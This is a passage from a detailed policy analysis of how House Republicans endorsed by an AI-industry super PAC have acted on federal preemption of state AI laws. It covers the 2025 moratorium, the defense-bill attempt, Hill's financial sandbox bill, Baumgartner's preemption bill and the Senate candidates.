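The text he was defending did just that, at least for a while. It did not require Congress to write a standard and would not have expired early if Congress failed to, so his promise depended on his committee producing one. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none. If the House version had become law in July 2025, states would have gone 17 months without being able to enforce most of their AI laws, with nothing federal in their place. This shows the risk of overriding state laws before replacing them, though it does not prove that Guthrie was insincere. With the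 moratorium in force, companies and Democrats might have bargained differently, especially Democrats, who would have needed a federal bill to get any rules at all.

Guthrie also conceded a mistake in how he had handled his own party on the AI moratorium. "We didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've," he said, according to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*. On data privacy, by contrast, his staff set out to build agreement among the committee's Republicans while they drafted, consulted widely, and took public comments. The moratorium had none of that preparation, and Republicans who had never discussed it had to defend it to their governors.

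Guthrie clearly belongs at the second level of the evidence scale, which covers members who have used an office to advance preemption. A committee chairman decides what goes into his committee's share of a budget bill, and Guthrie kept defending the provision for weeks while the Senate dismantled it.

### Scalise and the defense bill

Scalise led the next attempt. In November 2025 he told Punchbowl News that House Republican leaders were considering adding a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, StateScoop reported. Neither party wants to be blamed for letting this annual defense policy bill fail, so members often try to add unrelated provisions that could not pass alone.

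The timing made this attempt difficult. Neither the House nor the Senate had included preemption in the defense bill it had already passed, and no one had published the text of a provision, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak Into the NDAA*. The provision would have had to be added while the two chambers' Armed Services committees negotiated the final version, which members could then only accept or reject as a whole. In a letter led by Representative Doris Matsui of California, House Democrats accused the Republicans of "bypassing the regular committee process" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). The complaint was accurate, although Democrats have also put unrelated provisions into defense bills.

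On December 2 Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill, telling reporters that it "wasn't the best place" and that "we're still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) counted this as the technology companies' second such defeat of the year, even though they had the backing of the White House's AI chief. The moratorium had at least passed the House in May, as Quartz pointed out, but this version never got to a vote there.

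Scalise's own explanation, quoted by PYMNTS, was that the defense bill is one "that you have to build a separate coalition on". He meant that the bill already needs its own majority of members who care about troops, bases and weapons, and that an unrelated fight can break up that majority. Some Republicans usually vote against the defense bill, so leaders count on Democrats to pass it, and Democrats were nearly united against preemption.

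Several Republican lawmakers and governors also fiercely opposed blocking state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, named Marjorie Taylor Greene, Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and Florida governor Ron DeSantis among the opponents. Greene had overlooked the moratorium in May, but by November opponents knew to look for one. About 280 state lawmakers wrote to Congress to oppose the idea, as did the association of state chief information officers. According to Smart Cities Dive, the association's director, Doug Robinson, noted that 45 states already had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material.

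The lack of a text made all this worse for Scalise. Supporters in Congress could not promise worried governors that their child-safety laws would survive, because they had seen no language protecting those laws. Opponents could describe the provision in the broadest terms, and no one could correct them. A published draft with exceptions might have won over some of the Republicans, though probably not enough Democrats.

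The episode shows how little a majority leader can do with the schedule alone. Scalise could decide when the House voted on the defense bill, but he had nothing like that control over what the Armed Services negotiators agreed to, and he could not risk the bill for an AI provision. Nine days later Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws, which did not require a vote in Congress.

In July 2026, consistent with his earlier statement that there was "still an interest", Scalise told CNBC that state laws were "hurting innovation" and that overriding them was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". He spoke seven weeks after Leading the Future endorsed him, so the remark can't have been a reason for the endorsement. There is also little reason to think the endorsement prompted the remark, given what he had attempted the previous fall.

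"Foundation" is a strong word for preemption, which most Democrats accept only as a concession. Taken literally, it would mean that House Republican leaders would not bring up an AI safety bill that left state laws alone. The Obernolte-Trahan draft, released a month earlier, met this condition. But Scalise did not say how many state laws he wanted to override or what federal duties he would accept in return, and Democrats would decide on those terms. Like Guthrie, he belongs at the second level of the scale, and the evidence is about equally good. Guthrie got further with his attempt, but Scalise made his after the Senate's 99-1 vote, when it was plain that he would have to give something up to get preemption.

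### The joint statement of March 20, 2026

House Republican leaders made one formal commitment on AI law between the defense-bill attempt and the endorsements. On March 20, the day the White House released its recommendations, Scalise and Guthrie issued a statement with Speaker Mike Johnson, Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan and Science Committee chair Brian Babin. The House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026) contains the full text.

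The five wrote that "Congress must take action" and praised the White House for providing "a roadmap to pursue legislation". They said such a law would give companies "much-needed certainty" while protecting consumers and children online, and that they looked forward to "working across the aisle to enact a national framework".

The five signers did not mention state laws. "Certainty" probably referred to them, since companies' usual complaint about state rules is that they differ and keep changing, and the White House document the five were praising called for preemption. Still, after two failed attempts at preemption in ten months, the signers described their goal in words a Democrat could have signed. They gave no date or bill number and did not promise a vote. The headline, which says the House "will work to implement" the framework, is firmer than the statement below it.

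The list of signers is more informative than the wording. Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science are the three committees most likely to claim parts of a broad AI bill, and the Speaker and majority leader control referral and the floor. With all five publicly supporting legislation, a preemption bill had no obvious opponent at any of the main steps. If it stalled, the likely reasons would be disagreement over its contents or a lack of votes or time.

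Of the five, only Scalise and Guthrie were on Leading the Future's May slate. Johnson, Jordan and Babin are also not among the six April endorsees named earlier, though that slate had twelve names. Because the statement does not mention state laws, it adds little to what Scalise and Guthrie had already done. On its own, it would put a signer at the weak end of the scale's third level.

### What Guthrie's committee did in 2026

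For a few months after the endorsements, Guthrie seemed ready to advance AI legislation. On July 1 he said that Congress needed a workable AI framework before the end of the year and that the recent bipartisan proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). Three weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to Guthrie's committee.

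In *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, Duball (2026) counted only 33 shared working days left for the House and Senate in 2026 as of July 21. The midterm campaign was about to take up most members' attention. The Senate was also pursuing its own package. Trump met Republican senators on July 20 about an AI bill built around the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, and that meeting opened another disagreement.

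Guthrie retreated at a Politico event on September 16, where he would not commit to a date for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and said it might not come until the following year. "A bill of that magnitude needs work," he said, according to a report reposted in *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026). *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) had reported the day before that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

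Guthrie's reason was a fair one. The bill was eight weeks old, Congress had been away for much of that time, and it would create new federal duties, auditors and emergency powers. Yet in May 2025 he had been much more eager to pass legislation than to perfect it, and his committee approved the much broader moratorium within days of publishing the text. That moratorium was part of a budget bill, which had a deadline and needed only Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act had no deadline and could not pass with Republican votes alone. Guthrie had also been embarrassed by one poorly prepared AI provision already and may not have wanted another.

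The delay hurt him. Democrats won the House in November, so from January 2027 a Democrat will decide whether and when the committee marks up an AI bill.

Guthrie put off the FRONTIER Act, a preemption bill, even though Leading the Future had endorsed him and OpenAI had announced support for key parts of the bill just before he spoke. OpenAI's president was one of the super PAC's main donors, but the two organizations are separate and may have wanted different things from the bill.

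Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Guthrie's committee may not deserve credit for many of them. The Science Committee marked up ten bills at a single meeting in June, and its chairman talked at length about AI in his published remarks (Babin, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Scalise is more responsible than Guthrie for bills stuck between committee and the floor, though with so few days left he had to leave many off the schedule.

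Energy legislation did much better. On September 16, the same day that Guthrie said AI rules might have to wait, the House passed a bill on who pays for the power that data centers use. On December 3, Trump signed a law to speed up permits for pipelines, power plants and other projects. Guthrie called it a "bipartisan compromise" that his committee's Republicans had worked on throughout the Congress, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). Faster permits were also on the White House's list of AI priorities, because data centers need so much electricity. Guthrie had said in 2025 that the industry wanted both energy and a regulatory framework, and the committee delivered only the energy.

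Democrats criticized the record. In an interview posted by his office, Lieu said he could not name a single law from House Republican leaders that term with "any guardrails on AI". He overlooked the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them. It went through Guthrie's committee and passed the House almost unanimously. Unlike the broader AI bills, it dealt with one harm, left state laws largely alone, and had support from both parties before it reached the floor.

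### Hudson

As chair of the NRCC, Hudson raises money and recruits candidates, but the job gives him no power over legislation. Leading the Future is not allowed to coordinate its advertising with the NRCC or with candidates, so the post does not let him direct the group's money, even if the two organizations are trying to elect the same people.

His influence on AI law comes from another position, as chair of Energy and Commerce's Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. The subcommittee covers telephone and internet service, broadcasting, and the airwaves. It also oversees the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Commerce Department office that distributes federal broadband grants. General rules on AI companies fit better in the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, which handles consumer protection. Obernolte and Trahan both belong to that subcommittee, according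 to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, though neither leads it.

Hudson's subcommittee matters more for two indirect ways of overriding state AI laws. One is through the FCC. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, has argued that the agency has a role in preempting burdensome state AI rules, and Trump told the agency in a December 2025 order to consider a national disclosure standard that would do so. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, rejected the idea at a subcommittee hearing in January 2026, saying Congress "has not given the agency that power" (Route Fifty, *House hearings highlight AI divides*, 2026). If he is right, a bill to give the FCC that power would probably start in Hudson's subcommittee.

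The other way is to attach conditions to federal broadband grants, as Cruz tried to do in 2025 and as Trump later threatened to do in his order. Hudson could call the officials in charge of those grants to testify and press them to be tougher or more lenient, but he could not change the terms of the grants without a vote of Congress.

No statement of his own on preempting state AI laws has come to light, so it is hard to tell how he would use any of these powers. His record consists of a vote for the 2025 budget bill, which all ten members of the slate voted for, and probably a vote for the moratorium in committee. Energy and Commerce then had 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats. If all 24 noes came from Democrats, all but one of the Republicans voted yes, including at least two of Guthrie, Hudson and Fedorchak.

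That puts Hudson at the fourth level, for members who have only voted for a larger package containing preemption. His campaign job may have encouraged him to say little, since he was responsible for protecting all Republican incumbents, and some Republican governors and members of Congress had opposed their leaders over preemption. Leading the Future had less public evidence of Hudson's support for preemption than of Scalise's or Guthrie's, and his two posts are a more likely explanation for the endorsement than anything he had said about state laws.

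### Fedorchak

Fedorchak was the most junior of the four. She won North Dakota's only House seat in 2024, after about twelve years on the state commission that regulates utilities. She then got a seat on Energy and Commerce, which is unusual for a new member. She had no chairmanship, so at a markup she could offer amendments and cast one vote.

Fedorchak concentrated on the electricity that AI requires. Her AI & Energy Working Group was meant to develop a legislative framework for powering AI "reliably, affordably, and sustainably", according to her office's *Fedorchak applauds White House AI framework* (2026). Her experience as a state regulator is most useful to the industry in this area, because a company that wants to build a data center has to deal with utilities, transmission lines and state regulators.

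Fedorchak's record on state AI laws is thin. In the same release, she said that the White House framework "strikes the right balance" between competitiveness and online safety, and that she wanted to "move a national framework forward" with her colleagues on the committee. Her main argument was that America, not China, should set the rules. Her office's description of the framework in the release also warns of a "fragmented patchwork of state regulations", but her own quoted statement does not include that phrase.

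Even so, she had praised a document that called for Congress to override state laws on AI development, and her office had listed that aim as one of its merits. This puts her at the third level of the scale, for members who have spoken or written in favor of preemption, but the case is weak because she had not proposed legislative text or said which state laws should be overridden.

Her own subject also raises the question of state power. States regulate the retail price of electricity, and North Dakota's utility commission would lose authority if Congress decided how to charge data centers. The bill the House passed in September 2026 avoided that. According to Saxena's outlet, Broadband Breakfast, it would require state utility regulators to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need, but each state would decide whether to adopt it. Congress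 has often used this method in electricity law. No one has seriously proposed it for AI safety, where the industry's complaint is that the states might decide differently.

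## Members outside the Energy and Commerce Committee: Hill, Baumgartner and Gooden

Hill, Baumgartner and Gooden did not sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, so they had no vote when it marked up an AI bill, and Leading the Future must have endorsed them for some other reason. Hill chaired a committee with power over AI in one industry. Baumgartner had written a bill to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws. Gooden chaired no full committee, and his endorsement is the hardest of the three to explain.

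### Hill's bill to let financial firms test AI

The Financial Services Committee handles legislation on banks, credit unions, stock markets, housing finance and the federal agencies that regulate them. It can therefore decide how a bank may use AI to approve loans or detect fraud, but it has little say over what a company such as OpenAI must do before releasing a model, which is the main subject of the Obernolte-Trahan bills.

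On May 13, 2026, nine days before the endorsements, Hill's committee approved several technology bills, according to Mass Insider (2026). Two passed with almost no opposition. One would direct the executive branch to plan how to protect the financial system from misuse of AI (52-0), and the other would direct banking regulators to study technology for detecting fraud (52-1). Hill's own bill, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, passed by a narrower vote of 33-19.

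Hill had introduced the bill in July 2025 with Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chairs the committee's subcommittee on AI and financial technology, and two Democrats, Ritchie Torres of New York and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Two Republican and two Democratic senators also backed it, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. Some other Democrats on the committee probably voted for it in May, since the committee's most partisan bills in April had drawn only 26 or 27 votes, but most of the committee's Democrats must have voted no.

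The bill would create a "regulatory sandbox", a program in which regulators relax some rules for a company while it tests a product within agreed limits. The committee changed the text before sending it to the full House, according to the June 24 entry in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026). The terms below are from the original bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) would let a company apply to its program if one of seven federal financial agencies regulates it. The seven include the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so brokers and online lenders could apply as well as banks. The program would not cover insurance. An AI developer that no financial agency regulates could not apply, though a bank could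 apply to test a product built on that developer's model.

The applicant would name a regulation it wanted the agency to waive or modify, and propose another way to comply. If a different financial agency had issued the regulation, both agencies would have to agree. They could waive only regulations, not statutes passed by Congress. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and a federal regulation specifies much of what a lender must tell someone it turns down for a loan. Agencies could change those requirements for a test, but the ban would remain.

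A test would have to last at least a year, and the bill sets no maximum. The company would propose an end date, but the agency would set it when approving the test and could extend it later. A lender could therefore operate under relaxed rules for many years if its regulator kept extending the test.

To win approval, the company would have to show that its project would probably benefit the public, for instance by expanding access to credit, and would improve efficiency, competition or risk management. The project could not endanger the financial system or national security, and it would have to be consistent with the aims of anti-money-laundering laws. The agency could limit the project's size and add other conditions. During the test, the agency could still punish fraud and "unsafe or unsound" practices. It could also ask a court to stop a project that put consumers in immediate danger,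 but that power appears among the provisions on denied applications, so a company might argue that it does not apply to approved ones.

Other terms favor the applicant. The agency would have to approve any application that met the conditions. It would have 120 days to decide and could extend that by another 120. If it still hadn't decided, the application would be approved automatically, so an understaffed agency could waive a rule by missing the deadline. A company whose application was rejected would still have 30 days before the agency could take enforcement action over the project.

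The bill does not require companies to tell customers they are part of a test or to compensate those who lose money, although an agency could make either a condition of approval. Agencies would report the results to Congress every year without naming the companies.

Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, called this a "free pass" to "run AI experiments on people" in its *AFR Statement on HFSC Passage of Disastrous AI Sandbox Legislation* (2026). "Free pass" is an exaggeration, because a company would have to offer a substitute for each rule and the regulator could reject it. The complaint about experiments is fairer, since people could apply for loans without knowing that the lender was operating under different rules. Hill argued at the markup that such tools allow "regulators and innovators to learn together". That is a benefit if existing rules assume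 that a person makes each decision, but regulators could learn just as much from a test that customers knew about.

### Hill on state laws

Hill's testing bill would bind only the seven federal agencies. It has no clause that preempts state laws or stops state attorneys general from enforcing them, so a bank with a federal waiver would still have to meet its state's requirements.

Critics nevertheless connect sandboxes with preemption. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen testified before Hill's committee in December 2025. The group warned in *From Principles to Policy* that industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws and replace them with voluntary or temporary schemes such as sandboxes. Congress could make Hill's bill the federal substitute for state laws on AI in finance, but it would have to add preemption to the bill.

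Hill appears to have said little in public about overriding state AI laws in general, but he supports overriding state privacy laws in finance. In April 2026 he, Steil, Barr and Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the GUARD Financial Data Act, which would set a single national standard for financial data privacy. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) advertised the bill's "robust data-level and entity-level preemption". Data-level preemption exempts certain information from state privacy laws, while entity-level preemption exempts the whole institution. Hill's committee announced the bill jointly with Guthrie's, which was promoting a similar bill for the rest of the economy.

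Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the GUARD Act would replace state rules with federal ones. Customers could get a copy of their data, former customers could ask a bank to delete theirs, and companies would need consent before disclosing sensitive information. The bill might also affect a few state AI rules, because states sometimes regulate automated decisions through their privacy laws, as Colorado did.

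On state AI laws, Hill belongs at the fourth level of the evidence scale, with members who had only voted for a larger package containing preemption. His privacy bill is limited evidence that he would support more, because privacy is a different subject and federal privacy rules for banks have a much longer history.

Cryptocurrency may have been one reason Leading the Future favored Hill, though the group has not said so. His committee also handles cryptocurrency, in which Andreessen Horowitz is a major investor, and at the May markup he praised a "landmark bill" to regulate digital assets that the House had passed the year before.

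### Baumgartner's preemption bill

Baumgartner introduced the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act on September 16, 2025, eleven weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the Senate's decision "a clear rejection" of a decade-long moratorium but sees "persistent structural pressures to centralize authority". Baumgartner's bill is a good example of that pressure. Two days after Baumgartner introduced the bill, Darrell Issa of California chaired a House Judiciary panel's hearing on the "Californication" of AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025).

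The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) would bar states and local governments for five years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The broadest of these terms, "automated decision systems," covers any process based on statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. This would include older tools such as ordinary credit scores.

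Under the bill, states could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect is to help companies deploy AI, as well as provisions that carry criminal penalties. They could also set requirements for the AI systems they buy or use themselves.

The bill also seems meant to protect general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but it is badly drafted, because the word "and" joins this exception to the one for laws that help AI deployment. Under a literal reading, a general consumer protection law would survive only if its main purpose was also to promote AI, and hardly any such law exists. A court might avoid that result by deciding that a general law does not "regulate" AI. Until then, companies could use the bill to challenge many state laws.

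Baumgartner's description of the bill is milder than its text. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), his office called it a moratorium on "new" state and local mandates that preserved "basic consumer protection laws". The bill covers existing laws as well as new ones and never mentions consumer protection. It cites Trump's January 2025 executive order about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The title cannot refer to his December 2025 order against state AI laws, which came three months after the announcement.

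The bill would assign new tasks to the federal government but impose no new duties on AI companies. Within 30 days, the president would have to send Congress an AI action plan with goals and deadlines, followed by yearly updates. Officials would review what agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. They would also list state laws that hindered that policy and advise Congress whether to change the scope or length of the moratorium.

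Under another clause, the bill gives agencies no new authority to regulate AI models. The bill's policy section mentions "national guardrails" to be developed during the five years, but Congress would not have to pass any. The moratorium that Guthrie defended had the same weakness.

Baumgartner's bill would block almost the same range of state laws as the ten-year moratorium, and the key phrases match nearly word for word. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, has compared the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which overrode state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". To match the moratorium's scope, that act would have had to override every state law regulating airplanes. The comparison applies equally well to Baumgartner's bill, even though the bill's findings call for preemption to "precisely define its scope".

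The main difference is that Baumgartner's ban would last half as long: five years, the same as the compromise that Cruz and Blackburn briefly agreed on in the Senate. Their version listed some kinds of state law it meant to spare, including laws on child online safety and deceptive business practices. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objected that states would still have to prove that such a law was not an "undue or disproportionate burden", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Baumgartner's bill has no such list. Laws against child sexual abuse material would mostly survive because they carry criminal penalties, but civil rules on chatbots and children would be much less secure.

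The bill stalled in committee. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5388* (2026) shows no cosponsors, so none of the other nine members on the May slate had signed on. The House referred the bill to twelve committees, with the Science Committee first, according to Plural Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). The FRONTIER Act went to two. The last action LegisLetter lists for H.R. 5388 is its referral to a subcommittee on oversight and investigations on December 19, 2025.

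Baumgartner is at the first level of the scale because he wrote a preemption bill. He committed himself to a specific text soon after the Senate's 99-1 vote, when he had little to gain from doing so. This is strong evidence that he wants preemption, but not that he can get it passed. If Leading the Future chose some members for their views rather than their power, he is the most likely example.

### What the two bills would do to a state lending law

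Suppose a state passes a law for lenders that use software to score loan applicants. Each lender must test its software every year for racial bias and send the results to the state. If a lender refuses a loan because of the software, it must tell the applicant which factors counted most. A lender that breaks these rules pays a civil fine, and one that knowingly falsifies its test results commits a crime. The state also has an older law against racial discrimination in lending, which applies whether or not a lender uses software.

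| Rule | Under Hill's testing bill | Under Baumgartner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| State duty to test scoring software for bias | Stays in force | Unenforceable for five years |
| State duty to explain refusals based on software | Stays in force | Unenforceable for five years |
| State crime of falsifying test results | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| State ban on discrimination by any lender | Stays in force | Probably stays, but the wording leaves doubt |
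| Federal regulation on explaining refusals | Agencies could waive or modify it for an approved test | No direct effect |

Under Hill's bill, federal regulators might let a bank test a new way of explaining its refusals. The bank would still owe applicants the explanation that state law required, unless another federal law, such as the National Bank Act, already overrode that requirement. Where state law still applied, it would matter more than before, because it would be the only detailed rule fully in force during the test.

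Under Baumgartner's bill, the state would lose the testing and explanation rules because they directly regulate a score that influences lending decisions, which counts as an automated decision system. The state could try to save the rules by making every violation a crime, since the bill leaves criminal provisions in place. This exception would encourage states to choose the harshest kind of penalty, even though the bill is meant to make life easier for business.

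The older ban on discrimination would probably survive, but it would be harder to enforce. An applicant who suspects bias usually cannot see how the software works, and the state would no longer receive the test results. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee circulated, the American Civil Liberties Union similarly warned that the five-year Senate compromise would undermine state protections against AI discrimination in credit and other areas.

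If both bills became law, a lender could be exempt from the state's AI rules and, during an approved test, from some federal regulations. Federal statutes would still apply, as would the rules against fraud and unsound banking. Public Citizen's warning about sandboxes fits the two bills together better than Hill's bill alone.

### Gooden

Like the other nine, Gooden voted for the 2025 budget bill while it still contained the moratorium. That vote puts him at the fourth level of the scale, alongside Hudson and Hill. He was not among the four members who introduced Hill's testing bill. He also did not cosponsor Baumgartner's bill, but nobody else did either, so we can infer almost nothing from that.

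A super PAC may endorse a member because it likes his positions, or because he is likely to win and could be useful later, so the endorsement does not reveal his views.

Preemption could affect Gooden's own state, since Bullock expected the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act to override the Texas law on AI and child sexual abuse material. Gooden's constituents could reasonably ask whether he would accept that in exchange for federal safety rules, which is not clear from his budget vote.

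## The three members running for the Senate: Barr, Hern and Letlow

Barr, Hern and Letlow were giving up their House seats, so they had only about seven months left to vote in the House when Leading the Future endorsed them. A Senate term would keep them in Congress until January 2033. In the week of the endorsements, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reported that the group was "looking for allies in the next Congress" who would pass a national framework.

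### The Senate's part in preemption

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats in May 2026, so even a united party needed seven more votes. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation wrote that overriding state AI laws "will require bipartisan compromise", despite the administration's efforts.

Electing these three would not by itself reduce the number of Democratic votes needed, because Republicans already held all three seats. The group could still gain by replacing a Republican with a more reliable one, since each Republican who votes no means one more Democratic vote is needed. In Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025), Rand Paul of Kentucky said he opposed the moratorium because he disliked the "federal government telling the states what to do" on any issue. Better protections for children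 might win over a senator like Blackburn, but they would not address Paul's objection.

Republican unity matters even more in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. With 53 seats and the vice president to break a tie, the party can lose at most three of its own senators. Three new senators who firmly favor preemption could therefore decide the outcome, provided the provision survived the Byrd rule. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, planned to challenge the 2025 moratorium under that rule, and overcoming such a challenge takes 60 votes.

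Senators can also force a vote on a single provision more easily. House leaders had prevented a separate floor vote on the moratorium, but at the end of a Senate budget debate, members can offer one amendment after another. Blackburn used this process to force a vote that removed the moratorium. Mitch McConnell, Markwayne Mullin and Bill Cassidy, whose seats Barr, Hern and Letlow sought, all voted with her, though so did Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor.

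| Member | Seat | Race on May 22, 2026 | Republican rivals on preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr | Kentucky; McConnell was retiring | Won the primary on May 19 | Two main rivals in favor, one lesser-known rival against |
| Hern | Oklahoma; Mullin had left to run the Department of Homeland Security | Favorite in the June 16 primary | Best-known possible rivals had decided not to run |
| Letlow | Louisiana; Cassidy had lost the primary | June 27 runoff against John Fleming | Fleming's position unclear |

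Trump had endorsed all three.

### Barr

Barr sat on the Financial Services and Foreign Affairs committees and on the select committee on competition with China, according to the Clerk of the House's *Official Alphabetical List of the House of Representatives of the United States* (2025). LINK nky, a news site in northern Kentucky, reported during the primary campaign that he also chaired the Financial Services subcommittee on banks and other financial institutions. The post gave him influence over bank regulation, but Steil chaired the subcommittee on AI and financial technology. The China committee can investigate and make recommendations but cannot approve bills.

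At a Chamber of Commerce forum that LINK nky covered, Barr warned about China's growing abilities in AI and military technology. He wanted American companies to rely less on Chinese suppliers and trade more with other countries in the region. He also predicted that AI would help hold down inflation, and promoted cryptocurrency as a way to keep the United States ahead in finance. Andreessen Horowitz, a major cryptocurrency investor, had reasons to like Barr that were unrelated to state AI laws.

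Barr was much clearer about state AI laws than Hern or Letlow. Before the primary, Horn asked the Kentucky candidates about Trump's push to preempt those laws (*Kentucky's Senate candidates divided on how to handle artificial intelligence*). Barr supported it, arguing that Congress has the power to override state rules because AI is a matter of interstate commerce. Few opponents dispute that power, and his argument does not address whether Congress should use it or what should replace the state laws.

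Barr was also the most enthusiastic about AI among the Republicans Horn interviewed. Asked about job losses, he called himself a "free market guy" and said he would hesitate to intervene. He compared AI to the automobile and the internet, which disrupted work but in his view brought larger gains in productivity. He hoped to revive Kentucky's coal industry by using coal to power AI, and said he had discussed the idea with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Like the other candidates, however, he said he supported communities that do not want a data center.

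In 2025 Kentucky passed Senate Bill 4, which takes a risk-based approach to AI and deals mainly with how state agencies use it. WUKY's *Kentucky is among the states stepping into AI regulation* (2025) reported that the moratorium Barr had voted for as part of the budget bill could put the law on hold. The version of preemption he endorsed in 2026 threatened the law less, because Trump's proposals would leave states in charge of the AI they buy and use.

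Barr's two main Republican rivals, former state attorney general Daniel Cameron and entrepreneur Nate Morris, also agreed with Trump on preemption. Michael Faris, a lesser-known candidate, rejected preemption as an attack on states' rights and said his opponents supported it because it was "what their wealthy donors want". Donors may have had some influence, but Barr, Cameron and Morris were all still hoping for Trump's endorsement when Horn interviewed them, which would explain their answers just as well.

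None of the five Democrats with well-funded campaigns supported preemption under Trump. Charles Booker and Pamela Stevenson opposed it outright. Logan Forsythe saw the appeal of uniform rules but did not trust the Trump administration to write them, and Amy McGrath said she would have to review Trump's order. Preemption was therefore more likely to be an issue in the general election than it had been among the leading Republicans, but Barr started well ahead because Kentucky had not elected a Democratic senator since 1992.

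Barr belongs at the third level of the evidence scale, and the evidence for him is stronger than for Fedorchak because he endorsed preemption directly. He had also helped introduce Hill's financial privacy bill, which would override state privacy laws in one industry. But he had not written or advanced a bill to preempt state AI laws, and he did not tell Horn which of those laws he would leave in place.

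### Hern

Hern sat on the Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes and trade. The committee could change the tax treatment of data centers or the tariffs on imported chips, but it has little jurisdiction over a bill about state AI laws.

Hern's work on AI came through the House Republican Policy Committee, which develops proposals for the party but cannot amend or approve bills. In December 2025 he took part in a discussion of AI policy hosted by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, with Obernolte and Jim Harper, a senior fellow there. The committee's *Press Releases* lists the event, along with a meeting Hern had just held with the education secretary on returning education to the states. Taking part in the discussion does not show where he stands on preemption. Nor does wanting states to run their own schools, since many Republicans want states to have more power over education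 and less over AI.

By May 22 Hern no longer chaired the Policy Committee. He launched his Senate campaign on March 11, and Roll Call's *Hern launches bid for open Senate seat* (2026) noted that party rules required him to give up the post to run. Legis1's *Kevin Hern Senate Bid Kicks Off Race for Oklahoma's Open Seat* reported that he had already stepped down. House Republicans chose Obernolte to replace him on April 15, after the only other candidate withdrew, according to *House Republicans tap Obernolte for policy role* (McCarthy and Hill, 2026).

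Rep. Kevin Hern had endorsed Obernolte to succeed him as Republican Policy Committee chairman. In *Hern Congratulates Obernolte on Election as Republican Policy Committee Chairman*, published by his office, Hern praised Obernolte as a "strong voice" among House Republicans but did not mention AI. Seven weeks later, Obernolte released the Great American AI Act draft with Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) said Obernolte's leadership post gave the draft "institutional weight". Hern left the post to run for the Senate, but his departure may have helped preemption more than his time as chairman did.

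Hern's race was nearly settled when Leading the Future endorsed him. Trump had endorsed him two days after he entered, and the other Republicans thought to be considering the race then said they would not run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hern Sees Himself Replacing Mullin as House-Senate Go-Between* (2026). A week later, Nitzberg (2026), in *Trump-backed Senate hopeful gains momentum with top GOP endorsements*, reported that Senate Majority Leader Thune and Tim Scott, who ran the party's Senate campaign committee, had also endorsed him. Fox News' *House GOP leader launches Senate bid* predicted that the Republican nominee would be the favorite in November. Trump won Oklahoma by 66 percent to 32 in 2024, according to Club for Growth PAC (2026), a conservative group that also endorsed Hern.

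(A later Fox News report described the race as one for the last two years of Mullin's term. In fact that term was due to end in January 2027, so the November winner would get a full six years.)

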